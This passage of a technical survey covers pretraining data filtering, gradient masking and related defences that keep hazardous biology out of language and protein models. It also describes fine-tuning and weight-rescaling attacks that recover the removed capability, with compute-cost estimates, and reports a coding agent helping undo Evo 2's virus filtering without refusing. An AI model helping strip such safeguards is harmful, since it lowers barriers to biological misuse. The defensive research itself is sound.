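A developer can keep a subject out of training from the start, which is a broader version of leaving hazardous terms out of a distillation loss. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, so a model whose pretraining data omits a subject should have little for an attacker to recover. But the developer has to decide in advance what to remove from hundreds of millions of documents, and loses any useful material removed along with it.

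O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on hazardous biology.

### A word list and a classifier

The team filtered the 410 million web pages in two stages. The first stage checked each document for 6,178 scientific terms. To make this list, Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model, extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 papers in the WMDP biosecurity forget set, and the team kept only those that appeared often enough in those papers compared with ordinary biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went into the training data without going through the second stage. In the main phase of training, 8.42% of the web pages, or about 35 million, had two or more terms. In the final phase, which used a smaller collection with more science and more worked questions, 9.36% did.

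The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. Hazardous facts could also appear in other kinds of documents, so the team had another model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added these to the examples. The team rejected any document to which the classifier assigned more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

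That threshold favoured removing too much over removing too little. In a test, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. When the team instead set the classifier's threshold at 50%, so that it removed only pages it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the web pages. The word list alone removed about nine times as many. Running both stages on all the data added only 0.83% to the compute needed for training.

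### What the filtered models knew

The "strong" filter used only the word list throughout. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used the classifier to restore some of the flagged documents. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so training for the filtered ones repeated some of the remaining texts. The first WMDP column below gives scores on the 868 harder questions, and the second gives scores on the version without a lettered list of answers.

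| Model | Removed, main phase | Removed, final phase | WMDP, lettered | WMDP, unlettered | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the unlettered version, both filters lowered the score to about chance. On the lettered version, they removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The rest of that lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark. A filtered model could also do badly because it has seen too few such tests. To rule this out, the team fine-tuned one on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Its score rose by two points, and so did the unfiltered model's.

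Filtering did not clearly lower the general scores. The model trained with the weak filter even scored higher, although with one training run per model, a two-point difference could easily be luck. A bigger concern is that the unfiltered model had little biosecurity knowledge to begin with. The team stopped training it once it scored above 50% on the full set of biosecurity questions, where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72%. Filtering therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a commercial model of the same size.

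### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training. Like RMU, circuit breaking keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. On hazardous text, it makes them perpendicular to the originals, which is meant to scramble whatever they encoded. In a second version, a simulated attacker disturbs the activations during training to elicit the hazardous knowledge. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the lettered questions and slightly worse on the unlettered ones.

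Each attack trained a model on the biosecurity forget set for two passes, or 10,000 steps in all, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than either version of circuit breaking did, and the team reports a more than tenfold improvement over defences added after training. The terms in the filter's word list also came from the forget set, so the attacks trained the models on the same kind of text the filter had removed.

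The defences differed more when the fine-tuning data was harmless. When the team fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biosecurity scores did not change. General articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models so much about pathogens. As with Łucki and colleagues' ten harmless texts, the obvious explanation is that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights, whereas the filtered models had none.

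Filtering did worse than circuit breaking against one attack that directly alters a model's activations while it reads a question. The attack raised the filtered models' scores on questions with lettered answer choices but not on questions without them, so the team suspects that it only improved their guessing. The team also cautions that a determined attacker might recover more than its own attacks did. The main fine-tuning runs all used one learning rate, and a different one might have worked better.

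Besides filtering out the real knowledge, the team tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with wrong facts and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on the lettered questions, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. The false material may still have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

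### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use the missing information when it is supplied in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, and asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

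Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. The two defences therefore cover different weaknesses. Together they also did better than either alone against altered activations and against prompts that contained sample questions with their answers. But none of the team's models, including those with both defences, withstood being fine-tuned and then given the abstract.

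O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right document with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less convincing for a novice who has found several papers and cannot understand or combine them. A test whose answers each lie in one abstract doesn't measure how much a model would help that novice.

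### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or drop each text as a whole. Suppose a 500-token article on indoor farming contains 20 tokens about food poisoning, and the developer wants a model without medical knowledge. The developer must either lose 480 useful tokens or train on 20 medical ones. A model can learn from many short passages like this. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

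Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small for tests of dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. The training loss becomes

L = −Σ m_t · ln p(x_t | earlier tokens)

where m_t is 0 if token x_t is medical and 1 otherwise. In the first version of the method, loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. In the second, removal, the program also replaces each of them with a blank marker. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words because they help it predict the ordinary words that follow.

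Single tokens are hard to label because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features, and found 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to suitable neighbouring tokens, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Because this took too much compute to run on all the training data, they used the labels to train a smaller classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token.

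They then trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained with token filtering consistently predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly but had no noticeable effect on the rest of science or on other subjects.

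### How the gap changes with scale

Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering by how little compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need less than 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute for token removal and about 1/30 for document filtering. Both fractions shrank as model size increased.

The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than the trend. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size. By that estimate, the smallest model in the study, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/870 as much compute as the largest. The 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to rely on extrapolating the curve to models smaller than any in the study.

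To test tamper resistance, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, using the best learning rate for each, until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They again compared the results with RMU, this time applied to an unfiltered model.

| Defence, 1.8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
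| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

Removal did far better than masking, which suggests that a model can learn something useful to an attacker just from seeing medical words during training. Document filtering did surprisingly badly, given the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues reported for it. This is probably partly because Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against false alarms, while O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms to catch 98% of the hazardous documents. The two studies also measured recovery differently, Rathi and Radford by loss on medical papers and O'Brien and colleagues by answers to questions about pathogens.

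Under every defence, larger models could be retrained with a smaller share of their original training. RMU weakened fastest as models grew, so filtering's advantage over it increased even though filtering weakened too. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines the effect of scale in biological models, whose developers already use filtering as their main safeguard.

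Filtering also depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text. Large models can learn enough from what remains to keep much of their general ability, but the most aggressive filters in the experiments made the models worse at everything.

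### Confining a subject to removable weights

Another response to bad labels is to train on everything but control where in the network each subject is stored. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed doing this by masking the gradient:

Δθ = −η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

The mask m(x) depends on the training text x, and ⊙ multiplies the mask by the gradient separately for each weight. A text cannot change any weight for which its mask is zero. If hazardous texts change only one chosen set of weights, the developer can delete that set after training.

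The method can handle missing labels better than a filter because of an effect the researchers call absorption, in which unlabelled material collects in the chosen weights if it is related to the labelled material. In one experiment, they let a model learn the word "California" through only one dimension of its activations. The words most closely aligned with that dimension then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted how the model learned those words. In another, they removed what a 28-million-parameter model had learned from stories about trees and forests. When they labelled only some of those stories, deleting the chosen weights worked better than filtering.

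*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking (SGTM), a version that does less damage to the rest of the model. SGTM reserves a few parts of each layer for the unwanted subject and treats training texts in three ways.

| Label on the text | While the model reads it | Weights that the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All weights active | Reserved weights only |
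| Uncertain | All weights active | All |
| Safe | Reserved weights set to zero | The rest only |

The safe texts teach the rest of the network to manage without the reserved weights, which the developer finally sets to zero for good.

A simple case shows how absorption could work. Let a model's grasp of a subject be r + f, where f sits in the reserved weights and r in the rest, and let training minimise

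L = ½(r + f − 1)²

Suppose the labelled texts have already raised f to 0.9 while r is still 0. The error for an unlabelled text on the subject is then only 0.1. If r and f learn at the same rate, training raises each by 0.05, and deleting f leaves the model with 0.05. A filtered model has no f, so the same unlabelled texts would eventually raise r to 1.

Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked. Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

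They then trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia with biology filtered out. One filter dropped only the articles classed as biology, and a stricter one also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For the attack, they fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
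| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Undoing SGTM took two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained, compared with about a tenth for RMU. This is what one would expect if SGTM and the filters had kept the model from learning biology, while RMU had hidden what the model learned.

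SGTM resisted the attack no better than the strict filter did, but it preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It also slowed learning of general subjects by 5–6%. This weakness may explain some of its early resistance, because later in the attack it behaved like an equally weak model trained with the biology filter. Neither model was large enough to test on WMDP, so all of these results are losses on text. Shilov and colleagues expect facts supplied in a prompt to be the same problem for SGTM as for filtering.

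Later work has scaled up the approach and made it more flexible. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each of several subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, a removable module. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering reduced their ability in the removed subject by increasing amounts but still had little effect on the others, which agrees with Rathi and Radford's results. One training run can also produce several versions of a model. Producing versions for five combinations of subjects took a fifth of the compute needed to train a separate filtered model for each. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which already divide their weights into separate blocks called experts. It moves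 hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

Before an open-weight release, the developer must delete the reserved weights. The complete version remains useful for trusted users, but if it leaked, an attacker would not need to retrain it.

### Training against the subject

Filtering gives a model no instruction about the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add one by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. They ranked web pages by medical content and filtered out those that made up the top 20% of tokens. Ordinary training ran on the rest, and after every 50 steps the program took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical pages, those in the top 5%:

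θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L_pred(medical)

The strength c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent alone ruins a finished model. Here the ordinary steps keep rebuilding general ability between the damaging ones, which fits Bruce Lee's view that lasting removal needs both damage and repair. Glarou and Jaggi tried six gentler losses in a small model, including one designed to maximize entropy, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

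The next table shows how many million PubMed tokens it took for each model to match an unfiltered one on medical papers. Here RMU is applied in addition to document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
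| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

DETER's advantage grows quickly with model size, although the change in c makes the last step of the trend less certain. Token removal did much worse here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment, where it needed nearly nine times as many tokens as document filtering. Rathi and Radford's largest model was bigger, and the two teams removed different amounts of text.

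To measure the downsides of filtering, Glarou and Jaggi recorded how much worse each model predicted the correct answers to test questions. These are the increases in loss for the largest models, compared with no filtering.

| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token removal | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
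| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

DETER reduced performance on biology, the closest subject worth keeping, about half as much as RMU did, although in the smallest model it had reduced it more than any other method. Starting the ascent steps later in training increased resistance, but in the 521-million-parameter model it also raised the loss on biology from +0.70 to +1.02.

A control experiment with DETER shows that a defence's scores before an attack can be misleading. Optimisers keep a running record of recent gradients, and DETER keeps separate records for the ordinary steps and the ascent steps. When the two shared a record in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, so the suppression looked far stronger. But nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model was no more resistant overall. Sharing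 the record also made the model almost useless at predicting biology papers.

DETER's results complicate the use of an oracle as the standard. If a document filter worked perfectly, the filtered model would be an oracle, and a method that only removed knowledge could at best match it. DETER's models learn medicine more slowly than models that have seen hardly any medical text. Some of the difference must be knowledge that the filter missed, but the ascent steps may also leave the weights in a state that makes medicine unusually hard to learn. That obstruction would still be useful to a developer, but an attacker might find a way around it that would not work on a model that simply lacked the knowledge.

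The amounts of text are tiny. Even for the largest DETER model, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of its training data, and O'Brien and colleagues' attack used almost 150 times as many. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens to undo a simple filter in a smaller model, while Glarou and Jaggi needed 100,000. The choice of text probably explains much of this difference. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of Wikipedia articles used in their attack. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up with it on PubMed partly by learning how medical papers are written, without learning much medicine. Rathi and Radford's comparison has the same weakness.

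Answers to medical questions are a better guide, and DETER kept some of its advantage on them. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models until it reached 0.08% of the original training, about 16 million tokens for the larger model. The DETER models were then still worse at medicine than the models with document filtering alone, but no worse than those with token removal.

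## Filtered protein models and the price of recovery

Rathi and Radford and the other teams built their filtered language models only as experiments, but some developers of biological models already publish filtered ones. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open, a model of proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Aaron Maiwald and colleagues from the AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere measured how much ability this kind of filtering removes and how much an attacker would pay to restore it.

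### Predicting amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of text, and a protein language model trains on millions of these strings. ESM-2, the design that Maiwald and colleagues used, learns by filling in gaps. The training program picks 15% of the positions in each chain, hides most of them, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the missing amino acids a higher probability. Evolution tends to preserve the amino acids that a protein needs to work, so a model that predicts them well has also learned something about which changes would damage the protein.

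Researchers use this to estimate the effect of a mutation without running an experiment. They hide one position and compare two of the model's probabilities:

s = ln p(mutant) − ln p(original)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.60 and the mutant 0.06, the score is about −2.3, and the model predicts a harmful change. A mutant with a probability of 0.30 would score −0.7.

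Maiwald and colleagues describe specialised biological models as typically open-weight. Most are far smaller than the leading language models, so a university group can train one and other laboratories can adapt it. According to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, three MIT graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, which predicts protein structures about as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. However, "typically open-weight" may be too strong for the field as a whole. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that developers released the weights of only about 23% of the models it covers, though 58% came with code for running them. Only 1.4% of biological models that are not large language models have any safeguards.

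### Leaving out the viruses

The team trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, about 315 billion, where a token is one amino acid. For each size, they trained one model on the full collection and others on filtered versions. The filters were nested, so each removed everything the narrower ones did.

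| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Proteins of viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins of viruses that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 models.

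They then gave the models three tests. The first measured prediction loss on 5,161 viral proteins and 3,000 others that no model had trained on. In the second, the models ranked mutations by the score above, and the team compared each ranking with laboratory measurements using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The third measured how well the models predicted which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds. The table shows how the tier 1 filter changed the first two results on viral proteins.

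| Parameters | Rise in prediction loss | Change in mutation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 in the loss means the filtered model typically gave the right amino acid a probability about 16% lower than the unfiltered model did. On the folding test, accuracy on viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points for the largest model. Performance on non-viral proteins barely changed. Prediction loss stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size, and the largest filtered model did slightly better on the folding test.

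The effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, while on non-viral proteins it rose by about 0.23 either way. Rathi and Radford found the same widening gap in language models, as did *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the difference between any two sizes could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a steady rise in loss across five sizes.

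These figures may understate what filtering would do to a fully trained model. The team stopped training after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. In the 650-million-parameter models, the gap between tier 0 and no filtering was still growing when training ended.

Broader filters raised the loss on viral proteins more, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the tier 3 filter raised it by 0.102. The tier 0 filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised it by 0.161.

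### A loss concentrated in retroviruses

In the 3-billion-parameter tier 1 model, Retroviridae, the virus family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in prediction loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. The family with the next-largest share accounted for less than 7%.

Mutation prediction shows a similar pattern. Six of the 31 viral experiments used to test it involved retroviruses, and the correlation on those fell by an average of 0.342. They accounted for just over half of the overall average fall of 0.124, which would have been about 0.07 without them. Retroviruses were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering harmed mutation prediction. On nine experiments with the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by just 0.018.

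Filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins far better than those of any other viral family. This is a problem for biosecurity because the filter had the least effect where the model was already poor, including on some of the viruses that governments worry about most. At 650 million parameters, the tier 1 filter raised the loss by 0.361 on human viruses that are not on official control lists, by 0.070 on listed viruses other than influenza A, and by 0.008 on influenza A. ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, so the same filter might remove more from a better model.

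### The compute needed for recovery

To find out what an attacker would have to spend, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They measured the cost in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) and converted it to the price of renting an H100, a processor widely used for AI. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. The team assumed that fine-tuning would achieve 34% of that and that an hour would cost $4. For 24 exaFLOPs, this gives

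24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,400 seconds ≈ 19.8 hours ≈ $79

The next table applies the same conversion to the prediction loss of the tier 0 models. The compute figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals. The last column is calculated from these figures and each model's operations per token.

| Parameters | Compute for full recovery | Cost | Share of original training tokens |
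|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 | under 0.05% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1.00–1.50 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the original training of the largest model took about

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

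or 5,700 exaFLOPs. Recovery therefore took about 0.25–0.4% as much compute as the original training. At the same prices, that original training would cost about $19,000. This limits what any safeguard in the weights could achieve for a model of this size, because an attacker with $19,000 and the right skills could train an unfiltered one from scratch.

Recovery takes little training partly because viral proteins made up less than 1% of the sequences. If they were of average length, the unfiltered model was trained on fewer than 3 billion viral tokens in total. The filtered model caught up after about 0.8 to 1.3 billion.

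The prices in the table are for the proteins that were slowest to recover, those of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, unlisted human viruses, which had lost the most, and influenza A, which had lost the least, had both recovered by the first test, for about $2 or less. Mutation prediction also cost less to recover, at roughly $16–23 for the largest model.

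At 650 million parameters, the attack slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026, which was more than filtering had raised it. The recovered model's scores on some individual mutation experiments also stayed below the unfiltered model's, by up to 0.136. Otherwise the recovery looks thorough. When the team trained the largest models further on laboratory measurements, the recovered model finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on viral proteins it had not trained on.

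An attacker could recover part of the removed capability without any of the withheld data. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone raised the filtered model's correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, but only 33% on a second set of experiments. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, leaving its correlation 0.091 higher than the filtered model's.

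### What the price leaves out

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 processors for their attacks. Maiwald and colleagues treat that as the total for four runs, which gives nearly 10 processor-hours for a full fine-tuning run, or about $50 at $5 per processor-hour. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Even if each run took 17 hours, it would cost only $170.

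The estimate is more reliable as the price of the attack than as the price of full recovery. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models substantially resisted the same 10,000-step attack. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to cost far more than the computing.

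For protein models, data is a weaker barrier. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, arguing that most of the relevant data is already public. But if a dangerous capability depended on measurements that nobody had yet published, controlling access to them could protect far more than filtering does. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, an earlier model of protein structure, cost around $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public archive of structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades to build.

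One result from Maiwald and colleagues supports this. When they removed only some viral families from the 650-million-parameter model's training data, the model got worse on those families but stayed about as good on the rest. The model evidently needed data from a family to do well on that family, so restricting data on one family would do little to protect against misuse of another.

An attacker also needs the skill to run the fine-tuning, but AI coding agents have reduced how much is required. In March 2026 Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to repeat an earlier study that had partly undone Evo 2's filtering. It took her one weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. James Black, the biologist who led the earlier study, had needed several weeks.

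This is more a proof of concept than a measurement. Lukosiute already knew how to train AI models and had training code that another team had published since Black's study. The model improved on the sequences used for fine-tuning, but its gain on a small set of unseen viral sequences was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues point out that other public models already outperform the fine-tuned Evo 2 on some tasks relevant to misuse. Still, the $760 covered computing time and the agent's own fees in a project with several false starts, so it may be closer to the cost of a first attempt than to that of a single successful run.

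Even full recovery on these tests would not show that a model could help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues describe their measures as proxies and say that no benchmark yet connects them to biological risk for this kind of model. They could also have overestimated the price of recovery, since they tested only one way of restoring the capability and used the same learning rate for every model size.

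### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the share of the original training needed for recovery rises with model size. They had expected larger models to recover from less data. Larger models did improve faster with each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had also left them further behind, and the wider gap outweighed the faster learning. They note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford, who found that the share falls with size in language models built like GPT-2.

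The rise is clear only up to 650 million parameters, where recovery took at least twice the share it did at 150 million. The range for 3 billion parameters overlaps the one for 650 million because the team tested the largest model at only four points. Recovering the largest model took more total computation, but the entire increase could be due to each token taking about four times as much computation.

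The two studies also calculated the share differently. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on 315 billion tokens, so the share rises whenever a larger model needs more tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more training data, so the share can fall even if recovery takes more tokens. The 650-million-parameter protein models needed 2.3 to 4 times as many tokens to recover as the 150-million-parameter ones. If their original training data had grown in proportion to model size, it would have increased by a factor of 4.3, and the share would have fallen. This is only a rough comparison, because changing the length of training would also change how much the filter removed.

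The method of calculation probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the language and protein results. In Glarou and Jaggi's language models, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as the models grew ninefold. The protein models needed more tokens as they grew, at least up to 650 million parameters. One possible reason is the fine-tuning data. The language models may have caught up partly by learning how medical papers are written, which a larger model can do quickly, whereas the protein models trained on the very material the filter had removed.

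*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* includes larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, but fine-tunes every model on the same small sample, about 0.5 million tokens per subject. The results therefore show how much ability returns after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, but not how much fine-tuning full recovery takes. The researchers expect an attacker with much more data or compute to recover part of the removed capability even from filtered models.

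For an attacker, the total cost of recovery matters more than the share, and it rises with size in both kinds of model. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed fewer tokens than their smallest, but about seven times as much computation, because each token takes more computation to process. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if a protein model with 300 billion parameters needed the same number of tokens as their largest one, recovery would cost about $5,000–8,000. With ten times as many tokens, it would cost at most about $80,000, well within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker.

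## Whether slow relearning shows that knowledge is absent

Maiwald and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, judge removal by how much training it takes to reverse it. Slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is missing, because the speed of training also depends on how a network's weights represent its function. Anyone who has the weights can change that representation without changing any of the model's answers.

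### One function, many sets of weights

Take again the two-weight network used earlier to explain oracle matching, whose output is a · b. This time unlearning has lowered the output to 0.1, and an attacker wants to raise it to 1 by minimising

L = ½(ab − 1)²

The gradient is (ab − 1) · b for a, and (ab − 1) · a for b. If a is 0.1 and b is 1, the gradient for a is −0.9. Multiplying b by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves the output at 0.1, but the gradient for a becomes −9, and a has to rise by only 0.09 to reach the target, instead of 0.9. The attack therefore starts about 100 times as fast.

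The table compares three versions of this model at a learning rate of 0.01. The forget loss is ½(ab − 0.1)², which is at its minimum in every row. Its sharpness, the greatest curvature in any direction, equals a² + b².

| Weights (a, b) | Output | Sharpness of forget loss | Gradients for a and b | Steps until output passes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.316, 0.316) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.28, −0.28 | about 220 |
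| (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.01 | −0.9, −0.09 | about 140 |
| (0.01, 10) | 0.1 | 100 | −9, −0.009 | 1 |

The fast and slow networks in the original example, with weights (0, 10) and (0, 0.1), also compute the same function, with their weights scaled differently. An attacker could turn the slow network, which seemed to lack the knowledge, into the fast one by multiplying its second weight by 100.

In a model this small, raising the learning rate has the same effect as rescaling. With a learning rate of 2.4 instead of 0.01, even the slowest version reaches about 1 in a single step. A real network contains millions of such products at different scales, and no single learning rate suits them all, so rescaling some of them can help even an attacker who has already tuned the learning rate.

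In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this freedom to criticise the theory that flat minima make networks perform better on new data. In a common type of network, they could make the loss as sharp as they liked, without affecting the output, by multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α. Rescaling can flatten the loss only so far, though. The sharpness of the two-weight model never falls below 0.2, and *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) estimates the corresponding lower limit for networks that multiply many matrices together.

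Language models' weights can also be rescaled without changing their predictions. Attention layers compute how much one token should influence another by multiplying a "key" from the first by a "query" from the second, and only the product matters. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied the query weights by c and divided the key weights by c. The predictions stayed the same, but the gradients changed by factors of 1/c and c, respectively. In the most extreme of 14 tests, Kim used gradients to choose which parts to delete from two versions of a text classifier that made identical predictions. After the deletions, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%. Eight published models that Kim checked already had slightly unequal query and key weights, so there is no reason to treat the scaling in which a model is released as special. According to *Symmetry in Neural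 Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), any invertible matrix can replace c in each attention head, which allows many more changes than scaling alone.

### What this does to flatness as a defence

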